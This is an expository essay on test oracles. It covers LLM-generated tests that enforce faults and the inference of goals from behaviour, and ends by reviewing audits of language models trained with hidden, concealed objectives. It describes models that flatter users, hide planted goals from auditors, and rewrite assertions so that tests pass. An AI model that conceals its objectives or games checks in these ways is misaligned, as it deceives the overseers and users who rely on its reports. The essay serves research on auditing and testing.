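Shamshiri, Just and colleagues (2015), in *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*, applied the test generators Randoop, EvoSuite and Agitar to the 357 faults in Defects4J, a collection of real faults from open-source Java programs that pairs each faulty version with the developers' fixed version. Together, the generated suites detected 55.7 percent of the faults (about 199), but only 19.9 percent of the individual suites detected a fault.

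The gap between the two figures comes from repetition. The blogger jifengwu2k (2022) notes in *Paper Reading Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults* that the researchers generated ten suites per tool for each fault to allow for randomness, and removed flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. A fault therefore counted as detected if any of about thirty suites caught it. A developer who runs one tool once should expect a result closer to the lower figure.

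Shamshiri and colleagues generated tests from the fixed versions and then ran them on the faulty ones. A test generated from the corrected fee code requires a fee of 0 for an order of 50, so it fails on the faulty code, which counts as a detection. Generating the test from the faulty code would only reproduce the shop's stored test.

The study thus simulates a programmer who breaks working code, and its results measure how well the tools protect against that mistake. A programmer whose code already contains the fault has no fixed version to generate tests from. The tools can reveal her fault only if it causes a crash or violates a contract, so the 55.7 percent figure is of very little use for predicting whether they will find it.

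Even with correct expected values, the tools missed 158 faults. Some suites never executed the faulty statement. In other cases the fault occurred but didn't reach an output that an assertion checked, and some faults depended on outside conditions such as the date and time. A test that places orders of 20 and 80 can't detect a fault that appears only at 50, whichever version of the code it was generated from.

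### What language models take from the code

A language model might do better because it can use names and comments, as it does when it proposes properties for a miner. The procedure name "freeDeliveryFrom50" strongly suggests the owners' policy, even if the code inside the procedure is wrong. Some researchers have therefore combined EvoSuite's prefixes with assertions written by a neural network, hoping the network would guess the intended result.

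Three researchers tested this hope on code from 24 Java repositories. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, gave models a piece of code, a test prefix and an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. They treated the original code as correct and made faulty versions by injecting small changes. The correct assertions pass on the original code and the wrong ones fail on it. Crossing the two kinds of code with the two kinds of assertion gives four cells. This table shows the percentage of right answers in each cell when the prompt also included the whole class and its documentation:

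| Model | Correct code, correct assertion | Faulty code, correct assertion | Correct code, wrong assertion | Faulty code, wrong assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2 | 39.0 | 81.1 | 96.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3 | 37.2 | 62.5 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3 | 46.6 | 66.3 | 77.5 |
| Codestral | 80.6 | 72.0 | 48.4 | 77.0 |

The most informative comparison is between the first two columns of figures, where the assertion is correct and only the code differs. The fault in the code lowers the models' accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points, which would not happen if they judged assertions by the intended behavior.

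The absolute levels mean less, because the models also differ in how readily they reject assertions. The three general-purpose models rejected many correct assertions even when the code was correct. Some of their explanations show that they had answered a different question, objecting that an assertion was true but too vague to be a useful test. By contrast, Codestral, which was built for programming, accepted more than half of the wrong assertions on correct code.

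The high scores in the last column don't show that a model would recognize a test that enforces a fault. The researchers took the wrong assertions from models' failed attempts to write assertions for the correct code. This procedure didn't ensure that a wrong assertion matched the injected fault, so many of the assertions probably disagreed with both versions of the code. A model could reject those by reading the faulty code alone. The design doesn't isolate the dangerous case for the shop, in which an assertion expects 5 for an order of 50 and the code returns 5.

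One model rejected a correct assertion, explaining that the procedure "is expected to return -2", when the only basis for −2 was the faulty code. Konstantinou and colleagues tried two corrections with GPT-4o-mini, asking it to summarize the procedure's behavior before judging the assertion and warning it that the code might be buggy. Accuracy changed a little, but the model still based most of its decisions on the code.

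They also repeated the first two cells with GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers. It accepted 92.5 percent of correct assertions next to correct code, much more than the older models, but only 65.4 percent next to faulty code. This 27-point drop is larger than any other model's. A likely reason is that a model that follows code more accurately also detects more mismatches between the code and the assertion, and without other evidence it tends to reject the assertion. All of these models are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

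Meaningful names provided some of the missing evidence. The researchers took 1,000 tests written by developers and removed these names in two steps. A test called "shouldThrowForExistingPath" became "test0", and then variables such as "path" became "var0". GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the fullest prompt fell from 62.5 to 58.2 percent after the first step and to 47.1 percent after the second. The largest drops were about 15 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, 10 for DeepSeek V3 and 7 for Codestral. Combining EvoSuite with a language model therefore has a drawback that is easy to miss, because EvoSuite's generic names leave out hints about intention that the model could have used.

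The models did somewhat better when they wrote assertions themselves. With the fullest prompt, 62 to 77 percent of their single assertions passed, depending on the model. But all the code in this part was correct, so an assertion could pass either because the model understood the code's purpose or because it worked out what the code returns. Konstantinou and colleagues also tested the passing assertions as regression tests by measuring what share of artificial faults they would catch later. The models' assertions caught slightly more than EvoSuite's on the same tests, 18 to 21 percent compared with 17 to 20 percent, and the models were ahead in 11 of 12 comparisons.

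### Fault-enforcing tests in three Python projects

The Java experiment judged assertions at one point in time, while *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) followed generated tests through the history of real projects. The study used 145 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that maintainers review before merging. Fifty came from SciPy, a scientific computing library, 50 from Qiskit, IBM's quantum computing framework, and 45 from pandas, a data analysis library.

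They treated the code after each change as correct and injected a total of 60,780 faults into it. The faults were mechanical edits, such as changing a constant or a comparison sign. One such edit, replacing "greater than or equal to" with "greater than", would produce the shop's fault.

Most of these faults were unsuitable for the experiment. The researchers discarded any fault that the project's own tests caught, since maintainers would presumably not have merged the change. To exclude edits that make no observable difference, they gave a language model both versions of the code and up to eight attempts to write a test that passes on the correct version and fails on the faulty one. If the model never succeeded, they dropped the fault.

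For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, acted as a developer's test generator. It received the code before the change, the faulty code after it, and the diff between them, but never the correct code. It had up to six turns to write a passing test that executed the changed lines, and it received the test result after each attempt.

The researchers then ran each final test on both the faulty and the correct code, which gives four possible classes. They kept 16,416 tests:

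| Class of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

A fault-enforcing test passes on faulty code and fails once someone corrects the fault. In every project, these tests were at least 3.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. The exact shares are uncertain because a minority of pull requests accounts for much of the total. For SciPy, the 95 percent interval runs from 8.4 to 26.2 percent. But fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones for every common type of injected fault, and in 92 of the 145 pull requests at least one fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

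In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with the default settings threw an exception, and the generated test required that exception. Randoop also assumes by default that exceptions are expected behavior. Between 37 and 57 percent of the fault-enforcing tests expected an exception, compared with 3 to 9 percent of the fault-revealing ones. Even excluding tests that expected an exception, there were 2.6 to 4.3 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones.

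Much of the imbalance arises because nearly all such tools accept a generated test only if it passes on the code they were given. A fault-revealing test, by definition, fails on faulty code, so the tools reject it when the given code is faulty. Every test they accept must then be either fault-enforcing or weak. Charoosaei and colleagues could find fault-revealing tests only because they also kept tests that still failed after the sixth turn, which existing tools would have thrown away.

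The rule can also turn a good test into a bad one. If the model writes a test with the correct fee of 0 at 50, the test fails on the shop's code, and the easiest way to make it pass is to change the expected fee to 5. *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), mentions research that found a "self-repair trap" of this kind, where repeated repair favored assertions that are easier to pass. Charoosaei and colleagues classified only the final tests, so their figures don't show how many revealed a fault before they were changed.

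The rule keeps tests that pass on the existing code and deletes those that fail. By their counts, 11,027 tests passed on the faulty code, and 2,482 of those (23 percent) enforced the fault. Another 5,389 tests failed, and 626 of those (12 percent) revealed the fault.

### How long the tests last

Charoosaei and colleagues tested whether wrong tests persist, since a wrong test would do little harm if it soon disappeared. They injected the same fault into later versions of the project, up to 49 pull requests further on, and ran the fault-enforcing test on each version with and without the fault. They followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and its test. At the end of the recorded history, 85.5 percent of the tests in SciPy, 82.8 percent in Qiskit and 90.9 percent in pandas still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others were dropped from the study because developers had rewritten the faulty lines.

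Only seven tests, all in pandas, ever began to detect their fault, in each case because the surrounding code had changed so that the fault caused a crash. The developers' own tests did better, but not by much outside SciPy. At least one of them later failed on the fault for 36.3 percent of the pairs in SciPy, 6.1 percent in Qiskit and 7.6 percent in pandas.

In a further simulation, Charoosaei and colleagues let faults accumulate in the same code, each with a test that enforced it, until some versions contained more than twenty. One fault disturbed the test that enforced another in only 55 of 44,974 runs. At the end, 83 to 92 percent of the faults still had a working test that enforced them, while the projects' own tests had individually caught only 14 to 30 percent. The researchers call the simulation a deliberately adverse stress test and don't offer it as a model of how faults accumulate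 in practice.

The persistence figures need similar caution because the researchers put the fault back into each later version themselves, and nobody was looking for it. Under these conditions, a test that requires a particular output will keep requiring it as long as the code around it stays the same. The result shows that ordinary development doesn't remove these tests by accident, but not how long they would last if a user reported the fault and a developer investigated.

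No human reviewed the tests in this study. Charoosaei and colleagues simulated a developer who accepts whatever the model produces. Some developers work this way, but a reviewer who knew what the change was for might have rejected many of the wrong tests, and nobody measured how many. The faults were also artificial, made by mechanical edits that differ from programmers' mistakes. Some of the faults that the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic, and the selection kept only faults that a model could detect, so the share of tests that revealed faults is probably higher than it would be for real code.

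The percentages apply only to faulty code, because every version in the experiment contained a fault that the project's tests had missed. Most changes in ordinary work would contain no such fault, so the rate for all generated tests should be much lower. A stronger model might also produce different rates. Charoosaei and colleagues suspect that better instruction-following could make the problem worse, because the model is told to write a test that passes, but they leave this to future research.

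### When existing behavior is worth recording

Because these tests record what the code currently does, they are bad at finding existing faults but good at detecting change. If the fee at 20 is right today, a generated test will fail if a later change alters it, and nobody has to write that test by hand. The Defects4J result is respectable as a measure of change detection. The three tools started from correct code and together caught more than half of the faults without a specification.

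The tests can also compare programs that should be interchangeable. According to slides from Randoop, its regression tests revealed serious inconsistencies among two versions of Sun's Java development kit and one of IBM's. Such a difference shows that code may behave differently when programmers move it from one version to another, though it doesn't show which version is wrong.

Some programmers record existing behavior on purpose. Before refactoring old code that lacks tests, they run it, note what it does and write tests that require the same behavior. Michael Feathers, who has written widely about such code, calls these characterization tests. Refactoring is meant to change how code is organized without changing what it does, so the old version is the right standard for this task, faults included. If the fee at 50 changes during a refactoring, the programmer has made a mistake, even if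 the new fee matches the owners' policy. She can correct the fee separately, so that she knows which change caused the difference.

Characterization tests are safe as long as everyone remembers what they are for. The test that required a fee of 5 during the refactoring may stay in the suite for years, and a programmer who finds it later may mistake it for the owners' policy. Naming the test "records current fee at 50, not checked against policy" instead of something generic like "test0" would prevent this.

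The trade magazine Dr. Dobb's recommends using a tool to generate tests from the whole project once, then running them on a server every day and having developers review the differences. If the old behavior is still correct, they fix the code. If somebody changed the behavior intentionally, they update the assertion, and if the test no longer checks anything useful, they delete it. The generated tests then only detect changes in behavior, and developers who know the purpose of the code decide whether those changes are correct.

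Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues point out in *How Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Influence Software Maintenance?* that every time a test fails, a developer has to decide whether the code has a fault or the test needs updating. They also note that generated tests are generally considered less readable than those that people write. Automatic generation saves time overall only if it saves more than developers spend on these decisions.

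A harder case is an old mistake that has since become a requirement. Suppose a reseller built its accounting software around the shop's actual bills, so the software expects a total of 55 on an order of 50 and rejects anything else. If the shop corrects the fee, the reseller's payments stop. With enough users, somebody will come to depend on almost any behavior a system shows, which programmers call Hyrum's law. The shop's owners may reasonably decide to keep the fee at 5, at least until the reseller has updated its software.

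The stored test is then correct because of the owners' decision, not because it agrees with the old code, and the owners need to know about the reseller to make that decision. The same test would be wrong for a shop whose customers paid 5 too much and never noticed, and no one could tell the two shops apart by running the code.

### Adding the intended behavior

The most direct remedy is to write the tests before the model has seen any code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compares tests written before and after the code on three collections of short programming tasks. Five language models wrote solutions from the task descriptions. From the faulty solutions that ran without crashing, the researchers excluded any that failed more than half of the reference tests, because those faults would be too easy to find, and kept the one whose fault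 was hardest to detect for each task. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14 percent of the faults, while tests written from the description alone, before any code, detected 25 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

This experiment complements the one on SciPy, Qiskit and pandas in two ways. The faults are real mistakes that models made, and the researchers dropped the acceptance rule. They let the models repair a test only if it failed to compile, not if it failed when run on the code. Detection still fell from 25 to 14 percent, so exposure to faulty code must lower detection by itself, apart from the reduction that the rule causes.

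Still, writing the tests first left three quarters of the faults undetected, partly because the faults were chosen to be hard. A model that misreads a description when writing the solution may also misread it the same way when writing the test. The tasks came with descriptions complete enough to program from, which many changes to real software lack.

Documentation can supply some of the missing information when the code is already there, but the gains vary. In the Java experiment, adding a procedure's documentation to the shortest prompt improved the four main models' recognition of correct assertions next to faulty code by 1 to 5 points. It also made them accept more of the wrong assertions next to faulty code, so part of the apparent benefit came from a greater tendency to accept any assertion. Across all four cells, the change ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.5.

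Earlier research that Konstantinou and colleagues cite found larger effects. Developer-written documentation improved the accuracy of generated oracles by up to 20 percent, and documentation written by a language model improved it by about 10 percent. Long comments with little information brought no measurable gain. A technique that turns Java documentation comments into oracles for exceptions, where guessing is especially risky, improved the fault-finding of EvoSuite's test suites by 8 percent and Randoop's by 16 percent, and reduced EvoSuite's false alarms by a third.

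The origin of the documentation matters as well as its content. Liang and colleagues warn that a description generated from buggy code is not independent of that code, even if the test generator sees only the description. If a model summarizes the shop's code as "delivery is free above 50", a second model that writes tests from the summary will reproduce the fault without reading the code. A comment the programmer wrote before the code, or a rule the owners wrote themselves, is much better evidence of what the code should do.

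When developers change an existing program, they often state the purpose of the change in the pull request. Liang and colleagues describe a tool called Testora that uses this stated purpose, along with the program's behavior before and after the change, to check whether the developer intended a difference in behavior. A plain regression test can't do this. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend that human reviewers likewise check a test's expected values against the specification or the pull request rather than the current code's output. Their own generator worked from the code and the differences between versions, so the study doesn't show how many fault-enforcing tests a good description would have prevented.

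They also suggest that tools should report failing tests as possible faults instead of repairing or discarding them. By their figures, a developer would have to examine about nine failing tests to find one that reveals a fault. The number would be higher in ordinary work, where most changes contain no fault, and few developers would tolerate that for long. The pull request could help developers decide which failing tests to examine first, because a test whose expected value matches the stated purpose of the change deserves attention before one whose expected value matches nothing in writing.

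## Inferring a reward function from an agent's behavior

Often nobody has written down what an agent is trying to achieve, so an observer has to infer it from what the agent does. Inverse reinforcement learning is a mathematical approach to this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which expresses the agent's goal numerically, and the agent learns by trial and error to score highly on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behavior and looks for a reward function that explains it.

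Knowing an agent's goal is more useful than copying its behavior. If a bridge closes, someone who knows that a taxi driver wants to reach the station quickly can find another way, while having memorized her routes would not help. They may also notice that her usual route is slow. An inferred goal could therefore reveal faults in the behavior it was inferred from, which a stored test of that behavior cannot do.

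To infer an agent's goal from its behavior, an observer has to assume something about how well the agent pursues that goal. The earliest methods, from Ng and Russell in 2000 and Abbeel and Ng in 2004, look for the reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later methods allow for random mistakes by assuming that the agent chooses an action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of the action's value. Under this assumption, a shopper who buys tea four times as often as coffee values tea more by ln 4, or about 1.4.

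This method works for occasional slips but not for failures that all go the same way. A man who resolves every morning to stop smoking but lights a cigarette every evening would appear to value the cigarette more than stopping. Perhaps he does, but that conclusion follows only from the assumption that his failures are random.

### One behavior, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the difficulty is general. They model an agent with a policy, a reward function and a planner. The policy π specifies what the agent does in every situation. The reward function R scores each action in each situation. The planner p, which may or may not be rational, turns the reward function into the policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and confusion.

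The observer sees the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann make this easier by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy, and so can predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching longer. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

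Suppose evaluators show a language model a series of business plans, each with a serious flaw, and the model praises every one. To keep things simple, say that it can only flatter the user or point out the flaw, and that "wanting" something means having a reward function that scores it highly. At least three readings fit the results:

| Reading | Reward function | Planner | Is the flattery a mistake? |
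|---|---|---|---|
| The model wants to flatter and does it well | 1 for flattery, 0 for pointing out the flaw | picks the action with the highest reward | never |
| The model wants to be accurate and fails | −1 for flattery, 0 for pointing out the flaw | picks the action with the lowest reward | every time |
| The model has no goal | 0 for everything | flatters whatever the reward function is | the question doesn't arise |

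The same three readings exist for any policy π. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever action π takes and 0 to every other action. Let p_g be the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, −p_g the planner that takes the action with the lowest, and p_π the planner that produces π whatever the reward. Then the pairs (p_g, R_π), (−p_g, −R_π) and (p_π, 0) all yield π. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate because each merely restates the policy.

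R_π scores an action by whether it matches the recorded one, as a regression oracle does. A test of the original agent based on R_π would pass everything the agent did, while one based on −R_π would fail all of it.

A more sensible account would give the model a goal and a specific weakness. Imagine that it answers geography questions correctly but overpraises users' own work. One reading is that it wants to be accurate and overrates whatever users show it. If p is that planner and R that reward function, the pair (−p, −R) also fits, where −p is the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do. The two reversals cancel out:

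(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

On this second reading, the model's reward function favors misinforming people. Giving the right capital of Australia is then a mistake, and the flattery is the only thing the model does well.

### Why simplicity doesn't decide

The obvious reason to reject the second reading is that it seems contrived. When theories fit the same data, scientists routinely prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

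Take any pair (p, R) that fits the behavior, including the true one. A program that produces the pair can produce the policy with one more step, by applying the planner to the reward function. A program that produces the policy can produce any of the degenerate pairs with a few more steps. If a and b are the lengths of these additions, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

In a reasonable programming language, a and b are small, so the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be, and a preference for simplicity can't eliminate them. The pair with the opposite reward function is just as hard to eliminate, because reversing two signs takes very little code.

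Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the readings people find sensible are considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favor the wrong answer. Their main example is anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Views of what is rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person from day to day, so any particular account includes choices that the behavior doesn't determine.

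The conjecture is plausible, but the result about opposite rewards doesn't need it. Even if a sensible reading turned out to be very simple, the same reading with the opposite reward would be nearly as simple. The argument is weaker where it relies on a "reasonable programming language", because one could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name and everything else has a long description. Armstrong and Mindermann admit this, and reply that ordinary languages need little code for operations such as changing a sign. Choosing a language because it favors the right answer would also require already knowing that answer.

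Acting on the wrong reward function can lead to large losses. Suppose an assistant must either flatter or correct on someone's behalf. The person values one at 1 and the other at −1, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. A wrong choice loses 2 compared with the right one, and tossing a coin loses 1 on average, half of the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever an assistant does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

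A normative assumption rules out the absurd readings. This is an assumption about what counts as a goal or a mistake, and it cannot be derived from observed behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. People often make such assumptions about each other and largely agree on them, for example that someone who swears after missing a train wanted to catch it. An evaluator also makes one when treating a model's later reconsideration as better evidence of its goal than its first answer. That may be a good assumption, but transcripts alone cannot establish it, however many the evaluator reads.

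### From people to language models

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about people and considered only their behavior, but their proofs don't depend on anything human, so they also apply to a language model judged by its outputs. The theorem already assumes complete knowledge of the policy, so it still holds when an evaluator runs the model on a million prompts and repeats each one, which is impossible with a person.

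An appendix to the same paper uses a poker game to explain why it could help evaluators of AI models to look inside them as well. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want him to win because she hopes to seduce him, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Both reward functions lead her to call, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

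Suppose someone can read the procedure in Alice's head. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob's favor. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the parts of the procedure are what they appear to be. A variable named "card estimate" might track something else, and the internal numbers of a language model have no names until a researcher assigns them.

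In other ways, a language model's goals are harder to infer than a person's. Observers can rely on shared human nature to fill in what a person's behavior leaves open, and they rarely need to consider that the person might have no goals. With a language model, they have to take that possibility seriously, and it's unclear how far the assumptions that work for people apply. Evaluators know what the developer trained the model to do, but training can fail, or succeed only on the cases it covered, so the training goal is only evidence about the model's goal.

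### Rules, dispositions and errors

Saul Kripke describes a version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has only added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Her earlier answers fit both functions, but if the skeptic is right, she should have answered 5 this time.

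One natural reply is that she meant addition because she was disposed to give the sum. If anyone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125. On this dispositional account, what a person would do, including in cases that never came up, determines which rule she follows.

Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry a digit, her dispositions match some odd function that isn't addition, and the dispositional account implies that she has been computing that function perfectly. The account makes whatever she would answer the right answer, but meaning addition commits her to the answer she *should* give, whether or not she would give it.

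Defenders of the dispositional account usually respond by appealing to ideal conditions. They ask what the agent would answer if she were rested, attentive and had unlimited memory. But the ideal conditions have to be the ones in which she stops making mistakes, and we can't identify those without already knowing which function she is trying to compute.

The objection applies to the shop whose code charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50. Judged only by what it is disposed to do, the code follows the rule "free above 50" without error. Kripke points out that a machine counts as malfunctioning only relative to what its designer intended. We can ask the shop's owners what they intended. For a language model, we can consult the developer's written standards, but they settle only some cases.

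Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, whose position is called interpretivism, offer a way to find mistakes without looking for a hidden fact behind the behavior. For Davidson, to interpret a speaker is to find the beliefs, desires and meanings that make the best overall sense of what she says and does. The interpreter has to assume that she is mostly consistent and mostly right, because errors make sense only against a background of success. Davidson's name for this assumption is the principle of charity. Dennett's intentional stance is similar. We treat something as a rational agent, attribute to it the goals it ought to have given its situation, and use them to predict what it will do. If the predictions work, the goals are real patterns in the behavior, even if the patterns have exceptions.

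Unlike the dispositional account, interpretivism thus gives the observer a goal that the agent can fail to reach. If a model answers 980 of 1,000 questions accurately and flatters in the other 20, the best interpretation is that it aims for accuracy and the 20 answers are errors. Charity also rules out the interpretation that the model wants to misinform people and keeps failing, since that would make it incompetent nearly all the time. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, charity is a useful normative assumption about planners.

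A systematic fault is harder to detect. If the model flatters in all 1,000 cases, the charitable interpretation is that flattery is its goal, not a fault, and that it achieves this goal very well. The tools that searched operating systems for deviations from common practice also missed consistent faults.

The intermediate case may be the most realistic. Suppose the 20 flattering answers are exactly those the model gave to users who showed it their own work. "It wants to be accurate, except about users' work" and "it wants to be accurate, but has a blind spot about users' work" are equally short and predict the same answers. Dennett accepts that two interpretations can sometimes do equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. This is awkward for an evaluator, because the first interpretation describes a preference and the second describes a fault.

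An interpretivist can reply that 1,000 answers are too narrow a sample, because the best interpretation has to cover everything the model does. If the model also advises others against flattery and revises its praise when questioned, the flattery may look like a lapse. This is a fair reply, and good evaluators do examine a wide range of behavior. But what a flattering model says about flattery is weak evidence, because agreeing that honesty matters is another way to please a user who seems to value honesty.

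Dennett's own example of a drinks machine points to a better source of evidence, which is what people use the machine for. The machine was built for American quarters but also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight. In the United States, accepting the Panamanian coin is an error. If somebody moves the machine to Panama and uses it for the local coins, accepting a quarter becomes the error because the machine's use has changed, even though nothing inside it has.

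### Models whose training goal is known

Researchers can test goal inference on a model they have trained toward a goal they chose. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this with two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward, and then tried to reconstruct that reward from the models' outputs.

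For each prompt, they paired an output from the trained model with one from the model before training. They then fitted a scoring rule, a weighted sum of the features a model computes from a text, to rank the first output above the second, with a heavier penalty for getting the order wrong. The reconstructed rewards classified sentences as toxic or harmless with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one. However, the smaller model's reconstruction caught only half of the toxic test sentences while passing 99 percent of the harmless ones, which would be about 75 percent accuracy on a balanced set.

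Joselowitz and colleagues gave the method labels, marking the outputs after training as good examples and the outputs before training as bad ones. This normative assumption determines the sign of the inferred reward. Swapping the labels would have made the same procedure return a reward for toxicity. The assumption was safe in this experiment because the researchers had done the training themselves, but an auditor of somebody else's model wouldn't know that the newer version was the better one.

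Even with the sign fixed, the method did not produce a unique reward function. Sixty rounds of fitting gave 60 candidates. Eight of these performed well and were about equally good at classifying sentences, but some relied on heavy penalties for toxic text and others on high rewards for harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as an advantage because practitioners can pick the version that suits their needs. That makes sense for someone who wants a reward function for training, but an auditor still can't tell which one the model has.

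In some runs the original training barely changed how toxic the outputs were. Reconstructing the reward function then failed too, with an accuracy of 50 percent for the smaller model, no better than chance. The similar toxicity before and after training suggests that the model never acquired the goal, so there was nothing to reconstruct and the failure need not count against the method. In all such experiments the "known" goal is the one the researchers trained for, so a mismatch may be due to the inference or to the training.

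As a further check, Joselowitz and colleagues trained fresh models on the reconstructed rewards and measured the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts. For the smaller model, it fell from 12.4 percent to 6.7 percent after training on the true reward and to 6.2 percent after training on the reconstruction. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7 percent to 22.2 percent and 22.3 percent, respectively. The larger model's result is weak evidence because even the true reward had hardly any effect.

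An overlapping group replaced the single answer with a range. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, start from a broad probability distribution over possible reward functions and narrow it in five rounds as more pairs of outputs come in. If θ is the list of weights in the scoring rule, and Δφ the difference between the features of the trained model's output and those of the untrained model's, then the probability that the first output is the preferred one is

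P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α θ·Δφ))

where α is a fixed constant. Weights that give the observed preferences a high probability become more credible. The distribution also provides a warning. The further a text was from the training examples, the more the plausible reward functions disagreed about it, so an auditor could tell where not to trust the result.

Bou and colleagues then trained models on the inferred reward after each round. After the first round, when many candidates were still plausible, the inferred reward classified text fairly well. But the model trained on it scored highly without writing anything useful, avoiding toxic words by losing the topic, repeating itself or breaking off. From the second round on, training on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. Training a model on a reward function is a more demanding test than classification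 because it exposes the function's errors on outputs that nobody had produced before.

They describe the narrowing as a reduction in non-identifiability, the problem that many reward functions explain the same behavior. It reduces only one kind, because the formula assumes that the trained model prefers higher rewards, and more data can distinguish between weights under that assumption. The opposite reward function with the opposite planner isn't among the candidates, so the narrowing is not evidence against it. A narrower range also isn't always more accurate. In one comparison, updating in several rounds made the distribution far narrower than a single round did, while accuracy stayed similar.

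### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Toxicity is an easy goal to guess, and the researchers in these experiments knew what they were looking for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up a harder test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They planted an objective in a model, trained the model to conceal it, and asked teams who didn't know the objective to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught the model 52 false claims about what reward models score highly, such as chocolate in recipes, even where it is inappropriate, and an element's atomic number in parentheses. Each resulting habit looks like a harmless oddity on its own, but together they fit a single goal, to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly. This is a strong example for an interpretivist,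 because the pattern shows up only when someone considers many kinds of behavior at once. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

Later researchers have tried to automate the search. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran an open replication of the same model, and the original model it was built from, on ordinary web text. They recorded which words became more likely after the extra training, whether or not the model would have written them. They then listed the words that rose most often, which included "Kotlin" (a programming language), "chocolate" and "aluminum", and linked words on the list to at least a third of the 52 claims.

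That fraction depends on having the claims available. "Chocolate" would give an auditor a good lead. "Math" is also on the list, and Kocher and colleagues match it to the claim that reward models give higher scores to answers that reassure users that math can be difficult. Nobody would guess that from the word alone. The list helps by showing what the extra training was about, but an auditor would still have to work out the goal.

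A model's internal features can show its objective more explicitly. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with three planted objectives: promoting an invented dessert brand, advocating Ptolemy's astronomy, and bringing up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers ranked features by how much more active they were in conversations that brought out the objective than in control conversations. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. For the dessert, the texts that activated it most strongly named the brand. The method worked well for confirming a suspicion, but an auditor who didn't already suspect the objective wouldn't know which conversations to compare.

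In *AuditBench*, the broadest study, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery and deferring to users who are wrong. They taught each behavior through either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods to train the models not to disclose it. A second language model, acting as the auditor, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behavior.

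The auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had another model write many document openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58 percent. It succeeded in 87 percent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, the average success rate across tools was 22 percent, and no tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points.

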